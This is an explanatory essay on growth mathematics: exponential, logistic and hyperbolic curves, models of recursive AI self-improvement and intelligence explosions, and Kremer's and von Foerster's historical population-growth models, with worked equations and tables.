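# Feedback loops, S-curves and accelerating growth: whether growth can run faster than exponential, and whether leaders can stay ahead

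## Growth curves and the quantities that describe them

In a feedback loop, the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Many technologies develop this way. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips, and machine tools cut the parts for better machine tools. Growth theorists study how such a loop affects the pace of progress in the long run. Each advance may come sooner than the last, the pace may hold steady, or further advances may become so much harder to find that progress slows despite the better tools.

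I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument for runaway growth its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes this passage and Good's forecast that people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.

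The weak point is the word "unquestionably", because Good assumes that each machine can design a better one but doesn't say how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next 2.5 percent, and each later improvement is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms. They argue that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on an input that stays scarce.

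History gives Good's argument little direct support. Single technologies tend to level off. The airspeed record, an example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), rose through several generations of engine but has since stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Whole economies have kept growing, but at a fairly even pace. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electricity, engines, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, compares US income per person since 1870 with a line rising at 2 percent a year. Income departs from the line during the Great Depression and the wartime recovery, but the line fits the whole period well.

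Reconciling the argument with the record requires knowing whether the feedback loop through a given technology raises its growth rate. Even if it does, total output may hardly respond, because the technology does not speed up some sectors of the economy. The shape of growth also determines how a head start changes over time. If everyone grows at the same constant percentage rate, a developer one year ahead keeps the same percentage advantage indefinitely. If the growth rate itself rises, the percentage gap created by that one-year lead widens, and if everyone approaches a common ceiling, the gap closes.

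### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is its size at a given moment, such as an income of 50,000 dollars a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises over a year. In the study of growth, acceleration means a rise in the growth rate. A savings account that earns a fixed 5 percent adds more dollars every year, but its growth is not accelerating because the rate stays the same.

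Growth can be fast without accelerating, though people often confuse the two. Suppose one country grows at 4 percent every year, while another starts at 1 percent and gains a tenth of a percentage point annually. Only the second country's growth is accelerating, even though it is slower than the first's for thirty years. Steady growth of 2 percent multiplies income almost twentyfold over 150 years with no acceleration. An invention that lifts a growth rate from 2 to 4 percent and leaves it there accelerates growth once, after which growth is steady at the higher rate.

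Good had in mind something stronger than a burst. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that a technology's growth rate rises with the technology's level while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stay fixed. The inputs have to stay fixed because a field can also speed up simply by continuing to hire researchers.

### Four curves

Here A is the level, A₀ is its starting value, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the amount that A gains per year at a given moment. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A. On a logarithmic chart, every doubling takes the same vertical distance, so the steepness of the line shows the growth rate.

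Linear growth adds a constant amount c each year, so dA/dt = c and A = A₀ + ct. A tank filling from a tap behaves this way. As the total grows, c becomes a smaller share of it, so the growth rate falls and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends towards the horizontal but never becomes flat.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its growth follows dA/dt = kA, which gives A = A₀eᵏᵗ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the example of an animal population, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 divided by k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so a quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

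The logistic curve is the standard S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling K. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), with the solution A = K/(1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e⁻ᵏᵗ). Ord builds it by taking the exponential equation and subtracting a term for some effect like overcrowding, which is tiny at first and later dominates. The growth rate, k(1 − A/K), falls from the start, which is easy to miss because the yearly additions keep growing until A reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and once A is above half the ceiling it cannot double again. On a logarithmic chart, the curve is nearly straight at first and gradually bends until it is flat.

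The equation dA/dt = kAᵖ gives hyperbolic growth when the growth exponent p is above 1, exponential growth at p = 1 and linear growth at p = 0. At p = ½, the level A grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear and slower than exponential. The growth rate is kAᵖ⁻¹, so it rises with the level when p is above 1. At p = 2, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − t/t\*), where t\* = 1/(kA₀), and each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Doubling the speed of the computers doubles the speed of these digital researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

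On a logarithmic chart, a hyperbola gets steeper until it is vertical at t\*, the finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite there. The formula must fail before t\*, though it may first fit well over an enormous range of levels. Hyperbolic growth need not look dramatic early on. When p is 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7 percent less time than the last, so the curve on a logarithmic chart is hard to tell from a straight line for a long while.

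People blur these distinctions in everyday language. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway" in which ever more intelligent entities would appear on ever shorter time scales, but exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Growth whose percentage rate rises is called super-exponential. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, and Ord points to others that never reach a singularity. If dA/dt = A log A, for instance, the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount each time A doubles. A eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite at every date.

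### Telling the curves apart from early data

Suppose four quantities, one on each curve, start at 100 and reach 110 a year later. The linear one grows by 10 a year and the exponential one by 10 percent a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 400, and the hyperbolic one has p = 2, which puts its singularity at year 11.

| Year | Linear | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
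| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 121 | 122 |
| 3 | 130 | 132 | 133 | 138 |
| 5 | 150 | 156 | 161 | 183 |
| 10 | 200 | 219 | 259 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 300 | 326 | 673 | formula no longer applies |
| 30 | 400 | 377 | 1,745 | formula no longer applies |

After two years, a measurement error of 2 percent is enough to hide the difference between the highest and lowest quantities. A ceiling far above the current level is even harder to detect. If the logistic quantity had a ceiling of 4,000, it would be 160.6 after five years, compared with 161.1 for the exponential.

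Researchers have run into this problem with AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. In 2025 METR reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and fitted an exponential curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. They also built a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then bends towards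 a plateau while the exponential keeps rising.

The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but this is weaker evidence for the S-curve than it seems, because the two curves were fitted differently. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 percent miss counts the same for a weak early model as for a strong recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the raw times, where the few longest horizons dominate the error. They call the comparison unfair themselves, and accept that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

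According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released after the analysis exceeded the S-curve's forecast. The essay compares this with earlier cases, including forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it continued. The new result counts against that particular curve and its ceiling, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling could still fit it. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* argues from finite resources that growth eventually ends, and Astral Codex Ten agrees. The disagreement is about when, and predicting that requires knowing something about the process behind the curve, as an epidemiologist knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people it can still infect.

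Astral Codex Ten proposes that when nobody understands a process, the default should be to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives rapid AI progress about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two. These numbers shouldn't be treated as measurements, since Astral Codex Ten concedes that the starting year is somewhat arbitrary.

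The choice of scale can also change the shape of a growth curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. But as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured in those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether chess progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and the same problem affects any single score for AI capability.

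### Elasticity, research effort and productivity

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If a farm uses 1 percent more fertiliser on the same land and harvests 0.2 percent more wheat, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertiliser is 0.2. If the elasticity is constant, it is the exponent on the input, so doubling the fertiliser multiplies the harvest by 2 to the power 0.2, a gain of about 15 percent. The growth exponent p is also an elasticity. It is the percentage by which yearly progress, dA/dt, rises when the level A is 1 percent higher. When p = 1, yearly progress rises in proportion to the level, so the growth rate stays constant.

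Research effort is the amount of work that goes into finding improvements over a given period. A chip company that goes from 100 engineers to 150 equally able ones has raised its research effort by 50 percent. In AI, research effort can include work by AI systems as well as by people.

Productivity is output per unit of input. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI training, where better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On average, efficiency doubled about every nine months. The two end points alone would fit any of the four curves.

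Economists apply the same ratio to research. If the chip company needs 150 engineers to get the 10 percent yearly improvement that 100 used to achieve, its research productivity has fallen by a third, even though its chips are still improving at the same rate.

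## When a feedback loop speeds growth up and when it slows down

A feedback loop accelerates growth only if each doubling of a technology more than doubles yearly progress, because every doubling has to add twice as much as the one before. Going from 100 to 200 adds 100, and going from 200 to 400 adds 200. If yearly progress also doubles, the second step takes as long as the first. If it rises but less than doubles, the second step takes longer, even though the technology improves by more each year than it used to.

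In the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, doubling the level A multiplies yearly progress by 2ᵖ, so each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the last. Successive doublings therefore take less time if p is above 1, more time if p is below 1, and the same time if p equals 1.

### Doubling times and the date of the singularity

If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 0.71 years when p = 1.5 and 1.41 years when p = 0.5. Each later doubling time changes by the same factor.

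| Doubling | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 1.41 years | 1 year | 0.71 years |
| Third | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Fifth | 4 years | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| Tenth | 22.6 years | 1 year | 16 days |
| First ten together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

If p = 1.5 and the first doubling takes one year, each later doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 1/(1 − 0.707), or about 3.4 years. The first ten multiply the level by about a thousand, and all the rest happen in the last 39 days.

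The same date follows from solving the equation. Write g₀ for the growth rate at the start, which is kA₀ᵖ⁻¹. Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kAᵖ by Aᵖ and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A = A₀[1 − (p − 1)g₀t]^(−1/(p − 1)).

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t\* = 1/((p − 1)g₀), and A goes to infinity at that time. When p is below 1, the bracket grows with time, and A rises as a power of time, without a ceiling or a singularity.

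The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p. A technology that starts out growing at 20 percent a year reaches its singularity after 10 years if p is 1.5, 50 years if p is 1.1 and 500 years if p is 1.01. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects forecasts, using an illustrative wide range of strengths for the feedback loop in AI research. Among the cases strong enough for a singularity, half reached it within 17.3 months, but 7 percent took more than ten years. The average waiting time was infinite, because p could be arbitrarily close to 1.

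### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent p combines several effects that have different causes. The economist Charles Jones separated them in 1995 with an equation for research, which Ord and most other modellers of AI research start from:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is research effort and δ sets how productive that effort is. The exponent λ is the elasticity of yearly progress with respect to effort. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises yearly progress by only 52 percent.

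The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β were zero, a constant research staff could raise A by the same percentage every year. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same staff can achieve by 24 percent if β is 0.4, and by half if β is 1.

With a constant staff, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. To keep the growth rate steady, the staff has to grow by β/λ percent for every 1 percent that A rises. Conversely, 1 percent more research effort eventually makes the technology λ/β percent better than it would otherwise have been. This ratio, λ/β, is the return to research, and it equals 1.5 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Jones explained steady technological growth by a growing population, which supplied ever more researchers. Evidence from ordinary industries fits this account. Cunningham and colleagues report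 that, from farming to semiconductors, the exponent on A has been well below 1 and steady progress has required rising research effort.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Now suppose AI systems can do all the research that people do. Let A stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work they perform per unit of computing, and let C be the computing power available to them. Research effort is then compute times efficiency, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

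dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If compute stays fixed, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1).

Doubling the efficiency of the AI systems doubles the research workforce that the same chips can run. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the workforce has the larger effect, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

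With β at 0.8 and λ at 0.6, growth slows down even though machines do all the research and can always design better machines. Good was therefore wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Papers use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent p, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the return to research, λ/β. Each exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, but the return alone does not determine the speed of growth. A return of 1.5 gives p = 1.1 if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, but p = 1.3 if λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. If the first doubling takes one year, the singularity comes after about 15 years in the first case and about 5 years in the second.

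The condition also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI supplies only a share s of the effort, and its work is interchangeable with people's, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises total effort by only s percent. The condition then becomes sλ/β > 1. If λ/β, the return to research, is 1.5, growth accelerates only when AI supplies more than two-thirds of the effort. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ from older feedback loops, such as the one in chip design, because AI systems can replace people in a growing share of the tasks.

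Ord points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited labour of a given kind might fail at tasks whose results nobody can clearly score.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In the power-law equation, any growth that accelerates for ever also reaches a singularity. Ord asked whether this is a fact about feedback loops or only about that equation. He replaced kAᵖ with an arbitrary function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

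t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity at that date. If it diverges, A does not become infinite in finite time. For kAᵖ, the test gives the date already derived when p is above 1 and no singularity when p is 1 or less.

The test also shows why dA/dt = A log A accelerates without a singularity, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite. The solution is A = A₀^(eᵗ), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A quantity that starts at 10 grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and each step takes the same time.

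Ord suggests that such a curve could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit a little from one another's findings. He later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2003. Ord reports that Kurzweil, though he is associated with the idea of a technological singularity, saw no way for a finite world to yield infinite knowledge. But even a small change to the formula, such as replacing A with A^0.99 because ideas had become slightly harder to find, would make growth eventually fall behind an exponential. Judged by the equation alone, double-exponential growth would be a special case of little practical importance.

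### The time one trip round the loop takes

The stronger part of Ord's analysis is about delay. A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy an improved AI system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time".

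If each trip around the loop takes one year and adds A² to the level A, a level that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², it would reach infinity after one year. With yearly trips, the level is always finite, because only a finite number of trips fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. In this example the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so a doubling time that approaches zero does not guarantee a singularity.

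Infinitely many trips can fit before a finite date only if their durations have a finite sum. They do in Solomonoff's model, where each trip takes half as long as the last. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and the nth 1/n of a year, the total grows without limit, but so slowly that about 12,000 trips fit into ten years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the durations have a finite sum and the level grows without bound. The gain on each trip can shrink, as long as the gains still add up to infinity.

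He illustrates the theorem with two extreme loops. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year (choosing years as the unit) and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n. The second loop's slightly shorter trips give it a singularity after roughly a century, while the first loop has none. But if both start at 1, then after four trips, a little over two years in, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. Whether a loop has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much will change over the next decade.

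Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times in AI can approach zero. Some loops run in seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that organises its own work, but these cover a small part of what makes a better AI researcher and would probably run out of improvements soon. Other loops take months or, for new chip-making equipment, decades. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much shorter it can get. Ord's view of how low the generation time can fall is also a judgement, and he suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

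Li and colleagues, who cite Ord's work on generation time, prove a related result for Jones's equation with AI labour. They assume that each improvement reaches the AI workforce after a fixed delay but immediately makes new ideas harder to find. Under these assumptions, no value of λ/β produces a singularity. If λ/β exceeds 1, growth still accelerates, and the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of λ/β during each delay. With a delay of three months and λ/β of 1.386, the number of digits in A doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof does not extend to a loop in which some improvements also feed back instantly.

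So a delay removes the singularity but does not change the threshold for acceleration. Whether it also rules out an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which a minimum generation time rules out. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which does not require a singularity. Ord warns that if AI research ran ten times faster along an otherwise unchanged curve, it would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but his theorem does not establish that.

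### Delay and the strength of the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out how fast a loop with a delay can amplify a gain. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the average number of people each patient infects. For AI, the reproduction number R measures how much further improvement a small gain in research ability produces on its next trip round the loop. It has three components:

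R = (boost to research productivity × share of the boost that reaches the successor) / rate at which research gets harder.

The share matters because AI-generated ideas may fail in testing, wait for human review or never make it into the next model. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. When AI labour is the labour input in Jones's equation and none of the boost is lost, R equals λ/β.

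Delay does not affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the loop can amplify a gain. If the delay is τ and research is very fast, the gain's growth rate approaches (ln R)/τ, which means the gain multiplies by R once per cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least about ten months to double. Hiring more researchers cannot shorten that minimum if R and the cycle stay the same, but cutting the cycle to three months halves it.

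Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop has become self-amplifying. In the simplest version of the model, more staff or computing power speeds up research without changing R. Conversely, a loop that has just passed R = 1 amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Burtsev argues for measuring whether each gain in AI research ability makes the next one easier, which a chart of benchmark scores cannot show.

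Several organisations can also form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, so gains would fade inside either one. If each also picks up improvements from the other worth 0.4, the combined number is 1.1 and gains grow. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share advances freely complete the later part of the path to highly advanced AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little, even though those that share freely put in 20 percent less effort. He chose these inputs to separate the mechanisms, so the figures are not forecasts.

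### How acceleration ends

Ord follows a practice from physics and treats t\* as the latest time by which some effect missing from the equation must have taken over. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues also treat infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. In a famous example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

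A minimum generation time may be the first of the missing effects to matter. Suppose each generation of AI is 20 percent better than the last, the first takes a year to produce, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, the singularity would come after five years. Now suppose no generation can take less than a month. The loop reaches that limit after about four years and eight months, and the level then grows exponentially, by a factor of about nine each year. At five years, when the original formula gives infinity, the level is 18 times its starting value.

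Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course. Growth would start exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time stopped falling, growth would settle into a faster exponential, then flatten as the technology neared a ceiling. This assumes that each cycle of the loop brings the same percentage gain. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, the fast phase would be linear.

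The ceiling could lie well below the limits of physics or intelligence. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and a shortage of training data as possible stopping points. If an accelerating loop has a ceiling K, for example dA/dt = kAᵖ(1 − A/K) with p > 1, the growth rate rises first and then falls, whereas on a logistic curve it only falls. The growth rate peaks when A reaches (p − 1)/p of the ceiling. That is halfway up for p = 2 but only a sixth of the way for p = 1.2, so a weak loop can stop accelerating long before the technology is close to its limit.

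Burtsev simulated this kind of temporary acceleration. In his model, research becomes harder without limit as capability nears a fixed frontier, so R must eventually fall below 1. He placed artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80 percent of the way there. Every run with feedback used a delay of six months. He set the pace without feedback so that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys.

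| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years to halfway | Years to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Weak, with R always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Stronger | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Strongest | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings the later milestone forward by 22 years. In the third scenario, R drops back below 1 well before the halfway mark, but the time gained remains. No data yet establish how strong the feedback is or where the frontier lies, so the table can be used to compare mechanisms but not to forecast dates. Burtsev adds that a new type of AI architecture could move the frontier outwards and start another period of acceleration.

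A measure can go to infinity just because a system becomes perfectly reliable. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean flawless performance on the kinds of task in the test, but it wouldn't guarantee ability on other kinds. By contrast, switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity, because one goes to infinity only if the other does.

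Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a loop will reach a singularity, because the integral test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. A growth exponent above 1 today is evidence of acceleration today, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the exponent may not stay constant. A rising growth rate does not prove that a singularity will occur either. If AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would follow a curve close to e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That curve accelerates forever but is finite at every date.

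## Population and ideas: why growth accelerated for millennia and then steadied

For most of history, the main feedback loop in the world economy was probably between population and ideas. A new crop or a better plough let the same land feed more people. More people had more ideas, and some of those ideas raised harvests again. The loop was stronger because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent another's. Any number of farmers can use the same method of harnessing an ox, even though only one at a time can use the ox. An invention takes the same effort to develop whether a thousand people use it or a million, so people in a large population have more inventions to draw on, even if none of them is especially inventive.

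### From more people to hyperbolic growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a model. Output depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A N^α T^(1−α).

Here A is the level of technology, N is population and T is a fixed amount of land. Because α is below 1, twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Kremer thought land's exponent, 1 − α, was at most about a third, since landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half the harvest and even in very poor economies some people work outside farming.

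If land's exponent is a third, income per person is proportional to A/N^(1/3), where A is technology and N is population. When technology improves by 1 percent, people are briefly better off, so the population grows by about 3 percent, which brings income back to its old level. This reflects Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population.

The other half of the loop is invention. In the simplest version, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population, so technology grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Population then grows at the rate 3gN, which gives dN/dt = 3gN². This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

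Growth can accelerate in this model even if ideas get harder to find. Jones's research equation and Malthus's assumption together imply that the growth rate of population, N, is proportional to N^(λ − β/3). That rate rises with population whenever the return to research, λ/β, is above one-third. The threshold is 1 for AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, but it is lower here because a 1 percent gain in farming technology fed 3 percent more potential inventors.

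### What the population figures show

In Kremer's figures, the world's population grew from 125,000 a million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. It was 2 percent in the 1960s.

Across Kremer's 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. Population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight. He also estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, and his results correspond to growth exponents between 1.9 and 2.4.

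Two quantities can rise together without one causing the other, and technology might have accelerated by itself, regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculated that technology would then need a growth exponent of about 4 to match the population record, so each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near that much.

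Kremer tested the model on regions that could not have exchanged ideas, because rising seas had cut them off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Comparing countries would be a poor test because ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich thanks to inventions made all over the world. The isolated regions began with similar technology, and the larger ones could hold more people. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when European voyages reconnected them. Kremer set the model to match the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) and calculated what it implied for the other regions.

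| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size made no difference, the chance of this order among the four inhabited regions would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

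The regions' order supports the model better than the amounts do. The model predicts less than a sixth of the population density Kremer reports for the Americas. Matching the Old World would also require population to raise growth about six times as strongly as it did in his long-run data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of population, because it covers only four or five regions, which also differed in soil, climate and native species.

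### The formula that reaches infinity in 2026

Von Foerster's 1960 curve, which he fitted with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, is similar but has no economic model behind it. They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running into limits. Using 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, they arrived at

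N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. The corresponding growth exponent is 2.01, almost exactly that of Kremer's simplest model. At any date, the next doubling takes about half the time that remains.

The year 1990 is 36.87 years before 2026.87. Raising 36.87 to the power 0.99 gives 35.6, and dividing 179 billion by 35.6 gives the formula's prediction for 1990, 5.03 billion. The table compares this and other predictions with population estimates, in billions. The estimates up to 1990 are Kremer's, the 1998 figure is from DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998), and the last is from the United Nations.

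| Date | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |

The formula did well for more than thirty years after publication. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted singularity, the actual population was still above the formula's prediction. By 1998 the prediction was slightly too high. In November 2022, four years before the singularity, the formula gave more than five times the actual population and growth of 25 percent a year, when actual growth was about 1 percent.

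Although the formula closely fits two thousand years of population data, it also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How rising income broke the loop

In Kremer's fuller model, the acceleration had to end because population cannot adjust instantly to better technology. When there were few people, technology improved so slowly that births easily kept up, and income stayed close to subsistence. As technology improved faster, population had to grow faster to absorb the gains. It did so only when people were somewhat better off, so income crept upwards. Eventually technology improved faster than any population could grow, and income began to rise steadily.

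At higher incomes, people had fewer children. Higher wages, particularly for women, meant that parents gave up more income to raise a child, and they also spent more on each child's education. The change from high birth and death rates to low ones is called the demographic transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break in the loop to about 1880, after which more output no longer led to more people.

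Worldwide, the slowdown came later. Population growth peaked at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s. In the 1980s it was 1.8 percent, below the 2.3 percent that Kremer's long-run relationship implied. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives about 1 percent for recent years and cites United Nations projections in which the rate keeps falling even if birth rates stay fairly high. Von Foerster and his colleagues had argued that people would need to control births deliberately to avoid being "squeezed to death", but in this account prosperity brings birth rates down.

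### Why growth stayed near 2 percent

The end of the population loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why income per person in the richest countries has since grown at a nearly constant 2 percent a year. Ideas were getting harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, growth should have slowed.

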